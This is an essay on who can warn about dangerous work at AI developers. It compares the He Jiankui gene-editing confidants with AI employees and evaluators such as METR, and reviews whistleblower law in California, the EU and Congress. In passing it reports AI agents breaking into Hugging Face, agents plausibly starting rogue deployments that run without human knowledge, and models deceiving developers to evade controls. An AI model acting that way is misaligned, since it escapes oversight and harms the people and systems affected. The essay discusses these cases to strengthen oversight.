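The remaining drawback is the loss of private advice. Such advice achieved little in this case, though it may have worked in others that never became public. The commission and the WHO committee reduced the problem by letting people report without requiring them to. A short list of triggers for reporting, as Barlevy and colleagues suggest, would also reduce it. A researcher could still discuss failed experiments, doubtful data and even the ethics of germline editing in confidence, and would lose that protection only if he said he meant to start a pregnancy.

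### Governments that do not act

All the hand-off plans depend heavily on national authorities. According to Manila Bulletin's *WHO details steps to ensure human gene editing is safe, ethical* (2021), Soumya Swaminathan, then WHO's chief scientist, said WHO could respond to an alert by demanding that a country's authorities act. WHO cannot enforce such a demand. Its committee wrote that WHO "cannot stipulate global policy" and should lead by moral persuasion.

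Persuasion may have worked once, after a Russian researcher announced that he wanted to edit CCR5 in embryos. In July 2019 WHO's Director-General urged regulators not to approve germline editing in patients, and Russia's health ministry said it would not approve the researcher's work. The WHO committee credited the Director-General's call. Barlevy and colleagues emphasised the outcry from other scientists, after which the researcher withdrew. But he had announced his plans openly, which made them harder for a government to ignore than a confidential letter.

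If a government ignored the letter, WHO could turn to journals and funders. Barlevy and colleagues suggest that He Jiankui might not have tried the experiment if he had known early on that journals would reject the resulting paper. But Nature's editors at first thought his manuscript worth reviewing, so journals would need a firm rule to deter anyone.

Some countries have no regulator to receive the letter. The commission wanted its channel to cover places without regulations, but left investigations to national regulators "where available". A similar gap already exists for three-person IVF, the technique that made John Zhang famous. In November 2026 the Center for Genetics and Society, citing an investigation by STAT, wrote that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to foreign patients. *Germline genome editing*, an article on how to regulate the field, argues more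 generally that no single mechanism will work, because countries differ in their aims and enforcement.

China would be better prepared to handle a report now than in 2018. Implanting an edited embryo is a crime there, and after the scandal the government approved a national committee on the ethics of science. Chinese authorities also punish researchers after harm occurs. In the same month, they dismissed two researchers over the death of a child in a gene-editing study, according to a Fierce Biotech story listed by the Center for Genetics and Society. A reporting channel, however, is meant to bring in the authorities before anyone is harmed.

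Barlevy and colleagues concede that no mechanism exists for reporting a country that permits irresponsible research by failing to act. The commission came closest to solving this by recommending public disclosure, since a regulator that expected publicity would have a reason to investigate. But it also wanted details kept private until after an investigation and set no deadline, so a regulator could keep a complaint secret by never investigating it.

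## Who learns of dangerous work at AI developers, and what they have done

He Jiankui's confidants heard of a single experiment, usually from him. At companies that build advanced AI, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), many more people could raise an alarm. An AI insider is anyone with non-public knowledge of such a company's work, whether as an employee, contractor, investor or outside tester. Insiders most often warn about AI agents that act against their instructions and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems until people can no longer control the pace.

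### The people who know

| Position | What they may learn | What they risk by speaking | Nearest figure in the He Jiankui case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Training plans, test results, accidents | Job, colleagues, shares | The embryologists |
| Former employee | The same, but increasingly out of date | Shares, a lawsuit | None known |
| Contractor | One part of a project | The contract | Ryan Ferrell, the publicist |
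| Board member | What executives or staff choose to tell them | The seat | Craig Mello, though his board only advised |
| Investor | Business plans | The value of the investment | The funds Steve Lombardi planned to approach |
| Outside evaluator | Internal models and documents, in confidence | Future access | Stephen Quake and Matthew Porteus |
| Government tester | Models before release | Future access | None known |
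| Friend at a rival company | Rumours and private remarks | The friendship | Mark DeWitt |

Almost all the known warnings have come from current and former employees. They did part of the work themselves, so they resemble He Jiankui's laboratory staff more than his confidants. They usually have better evidence than Quake or Porteus had, though sometimes only about their own part of the company. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former OpenAI employee who found safety procedures "very siloed" and could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

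Outside evaluators are the closest match to the confidants. They are specialists who work elsewhere, and a developer shows them, in confidence, work they have no authority to stop. The developer decides how much they see. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models before release. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models.

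In Reed and Elmore's parliamentary exchange *USA* (2026), a Foreign Office minister answered on 3 December that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment. Both accounts can be true if the refusals covered only some models, or if access has since resumed. The refusals don't show that either company was hiding anything. But testers can't report on a model they never receive, just as Rudolf Jaenisch had nothing more to report once He Jiankui stopped confiding in him.

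### Where the two cases match

The confidants had to apply the National Academies' conditions, some of which the committee itself called vague. AI developers write their own thresholds for when a model needs stronger precautions, and specialists can disagree about whether a company has reached one. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive non-public data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If METR could not be more certain with that data, an engineer who knew one project well could hardly have been sure there was anything to report.

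Quake left the ethics of the embryo trial to a hospital committee. An employee at an AI developer can similarly assume, sometimes too optimistically, that the safety team or an outside evaluator is handling a problem. METR (2026) wrote in a May review that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The conclusion may still have been right, but an employee who read only the company's report would have found it more reassuring than the evidence justified.

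Evaluators and developers also know each other. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Quake had a closer tie to He Jiankui, a former postdoctoral researcher in his laboratory, but nobody had asked Quake to act as a check on him.

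### Where they differ

The embryo trial had a decisive act, the transfer of an edited embryo to a woman's uterus, and a confidant could ask whether it had happened and expect a yes or no. Some AI incidents are as definite, such as the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. But if the danger is that AI research is becoming too fast to control, there may be no single decisive act. An insider who wants to speak before it is too late may have only a trend to describe.

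AI employees often have stronger financial and contractual reasons to stay silent than Porteus and DeWitt had. Many hold shares that could make them rich, and their contracts oblige them to keep the company's secrets. The two scientists had no known stake in He Jiankui's companies and, as far as is known, had signed no confidentiality agreement.

The largest difference is that the heads of AI companies warn publicly about their own industry, whereas none of He Jiankui's confidants raised a public alarm. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches about the danger to the UN Security Council that were very similar to his own. Another general warning therefore adds little. Outsiders lack evidence about particular systems and decisions,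 which insiders usually have to keep confidential.

### The dispute at OpenAI in 2024

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment, the research on making AI systems do what people intend. He said that safety culture had lost out to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

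The same month, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the future of AI, had refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed that the clause allowing it existed. The company dropped the clause and released former employees from the promise not to criticise it.

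On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they cover illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. He Jiankui's confidants faced a similar gap, since nobody was sure which authority's rules his plan broke. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

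Criticism of OpenAI continued after the letter. In August, Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's claim that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AI as capable as people, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) covered the departure that October of Miles Brundage, who led a policy team there, and a claim by another former researcher, Suchir Balaji, that OpenAI had broken copyright law in training its models. OpenAI maintains that such training is fair use. Balaji's allegation was unusual in naming a specific act that a court could judge.

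### Coxon and Robinson

Until 2026, most public criticism from departing staff concerned OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic that February. *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety* (Kara, 2026) interprets his departure as a sign of growing government pressure on company safety teams.

Jacob Coxon's departure drew far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (post reproduced in Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). By the next day the post had more than 115 million views. A week later the Center for AI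 Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran a headline crediting the resignation with bringing AI risk to public attention.

Coxon told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that he left two months before any of his shares vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation of the company. Giving up the money makes it harder to dismiss him as self-interested, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. He mainly disclosed a judgment about two companies rather than hidden facts about them.

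Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of what he said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and added that the belief that AI could kill people was sincere. Anthropic has long defended itself by arguing that it should reach powerful AI before less careful rivals do. That September, Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier", and Anthropic says it has begun taking voluntary steps toward that.

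David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI was more about how the company works. He said he had led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches, twelve of them by the count in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October, after three and a half years at OpenAI, he wrote in The Atlantic that the "culture is broken". His main argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was that releasing products, looking for problems and then improving safeguards "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted OpenAI to be as rigorous as a nuclear plant.

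OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. That does not quite answer Robinson, who objected to the method of improving safeguards after each failure. His example, the Hugging Face attack, was already public, so he could make the argument without revealing a secret. His years of writing the reports made his argument more credible.

Shortly before he resigned, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers over an alleged leak. No one has reported a link between his resignation and their departures. Still, an employee thinking of taking documents to a regulator or a reporter would have noticed what happened to the three researchers.

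### Leaving or staying

Five days after Robinson's essay, Bengio urged AI researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He thinks safety teams there are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also thinks none of these companies is ready to build AI safely, so he rejects the argument that each must win because its rivals would behave worse. He asks readers to join groups such as LawZero, the non-profit AI developer he founded, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

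Bengio concedes that people have real reasons to stay at AI companies, above all that insiders have "vastly more information and resources than the public does". Hubinger shows that someone can stay and still agree with a critic in public. William Hurlbut gave a reason similar to Bengio's for keeping close to He Jiankui, but he was a friend at Stanford who never learned that a trial was running. A safety researcher inside an AI company, by contrast, can run tests and see the results.

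People can also stay at AI developers out of habit. Coxon told Time that many colleagues had accepted the AI race as inevitable and were just trying to make their own work as safe as possible. Quake's two experts felt much the same way about edited babies.

Departures also change who is left to report. Suppose ten people on a project each have an independent 10 percent chance of reporting something dangerous, and their colleagues would never report it. The chance of at least one report is about 65 percent. If five of the ten resign in protest before the dangerous work begins, the chance falls to about 41 percent. Their resignations might alert the public or persuade the company to change course, which could do more good than staying. But a former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date, and nobody outside the company can replace it.

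Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, and explained his decision in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He believes competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. As an evaluator, he may have inside access to several of them. Between March and June 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR then reported publicly that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

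### What METR could say about Anthropic

Between mid-August and late October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked inside Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. During the project, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR evaluators nearly the same access to its systems as employees have (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026).

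The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Some of the evidence is public. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

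Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's evaluators wrote that the company had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for their conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

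METR had negotiated the right to share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, and to reveal that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis. Readers therefore know what METR believes and know that they cannot check most of the reasons. Redactions were less of a concern in the 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, because METR staff member Lucas Sato said that none of them had affected its conclusions.

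Anthropic's reason for secrecy is stronger than an ordinary claim to trade secrets. If its methods are making AI progress dangerously fast, publishing them would help every competitor speed up too. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing evidence would have helped a rival. Seeing the evidence might not settle the question, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it.

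On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that the reasons against publishing the evidence do not apply to showing it to a parliamentary committee in private. That seems right unless Anthropic doubts that the committee could keep it confidential. Byrne's proposal resembles the confidential hand-off that the WHO committee designed for genome editing, although a British committee has little power over an American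 company.

The report alarmed people even with the cuts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a simple extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he listed several ways the estimate could be wrong. Porteus could have raised an alarm the same way in 2018 by telling a senior colleague what he had concluded and saying which details he was withholding.

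Gyges doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only powers that Anthropic could take away. The last point is hard to dispute, since METR cannot order a pause and needs the goodwill of the companies it criticises. Despite its closeness to Anthropic, METR publicly faulted the company's risk reports in May and again in November. On 10 November, five days after the second review, Anthropic announced in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it was relying on what it expected from future models, so METR's criticism may not have been the reason.

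### Private warnings that had some effect

The public rarely learns of private warnings that work. METR documented a partial exception, its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025. Anthropic sent drafts in confidence, METR asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review "underwent several revisions as a result", according to METR. The stakes were modest, since the evaluators were improving an argument about models that people were already using.

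In 2023 OpenAI insiders took their concerns about Sam Altman to the board, which had the power to dismiss him. Helen Toner, who was on the board that year, said on a podcast in May 2024 that two executives had privately told the board they did not think Altman was the right person to lead the company, and had supplied documents. The board dismissed him in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, responded to Toner that an outside review had found the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. The case is therefore a poor example of a safety warning, but it shows that a board with the formal power to act may be unable to enforce its decision.

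The clearest success came from employees whose job was to look for problems, not from a dissident. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Jasper Jackson, writing in the newsletter Transformer, thought the decision looked good but argued that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it.

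## What law and contracts let AI insiders report

Whistleblower laws mostly stop an employer from punishing a worker who reports wrongdoing. These laws would help an engineer at an AI developer more than they would have helped Quake, Porteus or Mello, who did not work for He Jiankui's laboratory, heard about the experiment in confidence, and were unsure whether it broke any law. An AI insider in their position would need an office that accepts reports of a danger before anyone has clearly broken the law. An insider who had signed a confidentiality agreement, as outside evaluators usually do, would also need to know that the developer could not sue them over the report.

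California and the European Union now protect some AI insiders who report concerns, and members of the US Congress have proposed protecting more of them. Someone in the three scientists' position would have almost no protection under California's law but might have some under the EU's.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. Companies seldom publish how much computing they use. In late January, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, so staff elsewhere could not be certain that the law covered their employer.

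The strongest protection is for a "covered employee", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This could mean only a few members of the safety team, or it could include anyone who works on information security, because some thefts of a model count as critical safety incidents. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide how broadly the definition applies.

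Covered employees can report a danger even if nobody has broken a law, which California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, does not allow. But the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

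LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would a cyberattack that a person directed. New York's general law covers serious harm to even one person. An employee in California who thought AI research was becoming too fast to control would have to argue that it would lead to one of the listed incidents.

Other employees of a developer can report only violations of law, but SB 53 expanded what counts as one. It requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, and breaking the framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Because the company's safety commitments are now legal duties, any employee can report a breach of them to the government under section 1102.5.

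Under SB 53, covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. The law does not expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, even if the danger is imminent.

An employee whom the company punishes for reporting can ask a court for an injunction. Under SB 53, once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product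 launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her objections played no part in the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's rule on proof was written for disputes like this one, where the motive is hard to prove, though her concerns would probably not have met the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is too little to matter to a large developer. LawAI thinks a lawsuit by the employee could be a better deterrent.

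None of these protections covers outsiders. SB 53 leaves out contractors, and organisations that evaluate models are not protected if they make a report or even help a government investigation. Quake, Porteus and Mello would not have met the first condition, since none was an employee.

Outsiders have one place to send a report, California's Office of Emergency Services. It must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public but only has to read those from developers. The incident must already have happened, and most kinds involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer lost control of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could probably have qualified only on that ground. A plan like the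 one Porteus heard about would not qualify.

Nobody outside the government knows yet how many people have used these channels. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services must each publish annual figures starting in January 2027.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extended that protection to people who report breaches of the act, effective 2 August 2026.

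The directive covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. They must have learned of the breach through their work, but the breach can be at another organisation they deal with professionally. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions about a breach that is "very likely to occur".

The protection also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report, and the organisation the reporter works for. LawAI notes that California's law doesn't cover family members, although in the San Francisco area both spouses often work in the AI industry.

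The directive still doesn't cover dangers that involve no breach of the law, but the AI Act makes such cases rarer. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include foreseeable serious harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. A developer that knew of a danger on that scale and did nothing would probably be breaking the law, and establishing this would not require anyone to predict the number of deaths.

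Insiders can report to their company, to a national authority or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an encrypted online tool through which people can report anonymously and receive replies. The AI Act's whistleblower protection did not apply during the tool's first eight months, but the directive already protected people who reported certain related breaches, such as violations of product safety or privacy law.

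The AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and restrict or withdraw it from the EU market. California's authorities have less power. LawAI found that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless somebody has broken the law.

The directive also protects people who go public if they had reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or if they reasonably believed the public was in imminent or manifest danger. A contract cannot take these rights away.

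Mello was an unpaid adviser to the company and might count as a volunteer. The position of Quake and Porteus is less clear, and a court could decide either way. They learned of the plan as scientists talking to another scientist, which is arguably contact through work. But the directive is meant for people who could suffer retaliation in the setting where they learned of the breach, and neither man depended on He Jiankui for anything.

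The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, and many AI insiders live in California. They can send reports to the AI Office, but they would probably still have to rely on American law if their employers dismissed them.

### The bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security flaw that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Reporting such a failure would not require a broken law or a minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues write that federal law has used the same phrase for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe.

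Insiders could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone at the company with the power to act. Anyone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights.

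The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover what a person "reasonably believes", so a sincere but far-fetched fear would not qualify. This is a little stricter than the good-faith standard Luskin describes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

The bill defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work, so it protects outsiders only from whoever pays them. It would have stopped Stanford from punishing Quake for a report about somebody else's AI project, but nobody has suggested that Stanford was the reason he kept quiet. It would also stop METR, which took no payment from Anthropic, from firing an evaluator for a report about Anthropic, but Anthropic could still respond by ending METR's access.

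| Person with the information | California's SB 53 | EU law | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer at the developer | Protected for a catastrophic risk or a violation | Protected for a breach | Protected for a serious danger or a violation |
| Paid contractor, like Ryan Ferrell | No | Protected for a breach | Protected for a serious danger or a violation |
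| Unpaid adviser, like Mello | No | Possibly, as a volunteer | Only from his own employer |
| Evaluator whom the developer does not pay | No | Probably | Only from the evaluator's own employer |
| Scientist told in confidence, like Quake or Porteus | No | Unclear | Only from his own employer |

Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee the same day. BillTrack50 (2025) lists no action after that. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

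The other federal proposals could weaken state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reported that the draft contained whistleblower protections for employees and a three-year limit on state regulation. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the limit could displace three state laws on frontier developers.

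In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with Trahan among the co-sponsors. It has no whistleblower section. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of how they handle catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting.

SB 53's rules on frameworks and incident reports fall within those areas, but its protection of covered employees does not appear to. A safety engineer in California could probably still report a catastrophic risk. Other employees might no longer be able to cite a state framework rule. But the federal bill would require large developers to follow their own frameworks, and section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law. It is unclear whether "new" obligations include those already in force when the bill passes.

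The bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Company policies, evaluators' contracts and independent advice

Some developers made promises about internal reporting before SB 53 required a channel. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy, with a route to the board if the report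 concerned the official in charge. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

An internal channel is useful only if staff know about it and trust it. SB 53 requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights. Luskin (2025) praised this requirement in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. The Gallup survey of American scientists suggests that such notices help.

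Getting employees to trust the internal channel is harder. LawAI thinks companies could often work out who sent an anonymous report, particularly if only a small group could use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. Employees can also use the channel if they act in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. An employee who reported an honest hunch could therefore follow the rules and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed them.

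These channels are for staff, while an outside evaluator depends on a contract. The public usually learns the contract's terms only from what the evaluator discloses. METR said in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. Under its 2026 arrangement with Anthropic, METR kept the right to publish its main conclusions about risk. Both arrangements concern publication, and neither description covers whether METR could take a concern to a government in confidence, which an evaluator would most need to know before a dangerous launch.

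An insider who is unsure whether there is anything to report can seek advice first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. Porteus wished he had asked David Baltimore that kind of question. Psst, another non-profit, lets technology workers deposit information in an encrypted "safe", and its lawyers look for other deposits about the same problem.

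These services can clarify what a person knows and which laws apply. They cannot release anyone from a confidentiality agreement.

### An evaluator who learns of an unsafe launch

Suppose an engineer works for a non-profit evaluator in San Francisco. The non-profit tests a new model for a large developer under a confidentiality agreement and takes no payment. The model gives expert help with designing a biological weapon, which exceeds a limit in the developer's published framework. The developer replies that it will release the model in two weeks with a new filter that nobody outside the company has tested.

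The engineer should read the framework first. If it forbids releasing a model over the limit until an outsider has tested the safeguards, the launch would violate SB 53. If it lets executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough, the launch may be reckless but lawful, and the engineer is about as uncertain as Quake was.

In California, the engineer's safest step is to object in writing to the developer's own safety staff. The agreement almost certainly allows this, and it may achieve more than Porteus's private objection did. A member of the safety staff is probably a covered employee, and so could report the danger to the attorney general with SB 53's protection even if the framework permits the launch. But the engineer would be relying on someone else to act and would have no way of knowing whether they had.

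Reporting directly to the attorney general is riskier. SB 53 does not forbid it, but would not protect the engineer or the non-profit from the developer. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects any individual who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer could rely on it with some confidence if they believed the launch would break the framework, but not if they merely thought the launch dangerous. Even then, the protection is written for trade-secret claims, so the developer might still sue for breach of contract or refuse to work with the non-profit again.

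The Office of Emergency Services would be the wrong place to report this, because no incident has occurred. Publishing the result would break the agreement, with no clear legal protection.

The engineer's legal position might improve when the model is released. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played. If the summary hid the failed test, it could be an illegal misleading statement, and the engineer could report that, though only after the public had the model.

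Now suppose the non-profit is in Paris and the developer will offer the model in the EU. The engineer can report to the AI Office before the launch, because releasing a model with a known and poorly controlled weapons risk would probably breach the duty to reduce systemic risks. The engineer is not liable for breaking confidentiality terms if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The directive also treats cancelling a contract as a form of retaliation and protects the reporter's organisation, so the non-profit could challenge the developer if it ended the work because of the report. Whether an unpaid evaluator counts as a contractor or supplier is untested, but the directive's list of protected people is a minimum.

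Time is the main difficulty in Paris, because the launch is two weeks away and the directive allows an authority seven days to acknowledge a report and at least three months to say what it has done. The AI Office could move faster, and the engineer could go public if the danger seemed imminent, but that would be hard to judge without having seen the new filter at work.

The FRONTIER Act would change the California case most. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed assessor and give it unredacted access. The assessor would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the launch. An engineer working for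 a licensed assessor would no longer have to break a contract to give a warning. The Act would not help unlicensed evaluators or people who heard about the launch from a friend.

### Secrets, security and mistaken reports

Developers have good reasons to want reports kept confidential. A report might describe how a model gets past its safeguards or contain research methods that would speed up a competitor, and a government office can leak it or be hacked. SB 53 addresses part of this by exempting the reports from public records requests. Officials who pass a report on must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The person reporting has weaker protection, because LawAI found no requirement that the attorney general keep their name confidential.

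These concerns count much more strongly against protecting public disclosure than against protecting private reports to a regulator. AIWI wants the federal bill to protect going public only when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. It also wants to ban contracts that discourage people from reporting to the authorities, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission already does for reports about securities fraud. This ban would help outside evaluators more than protection for going public would, because they could approach a government without publishing anything.

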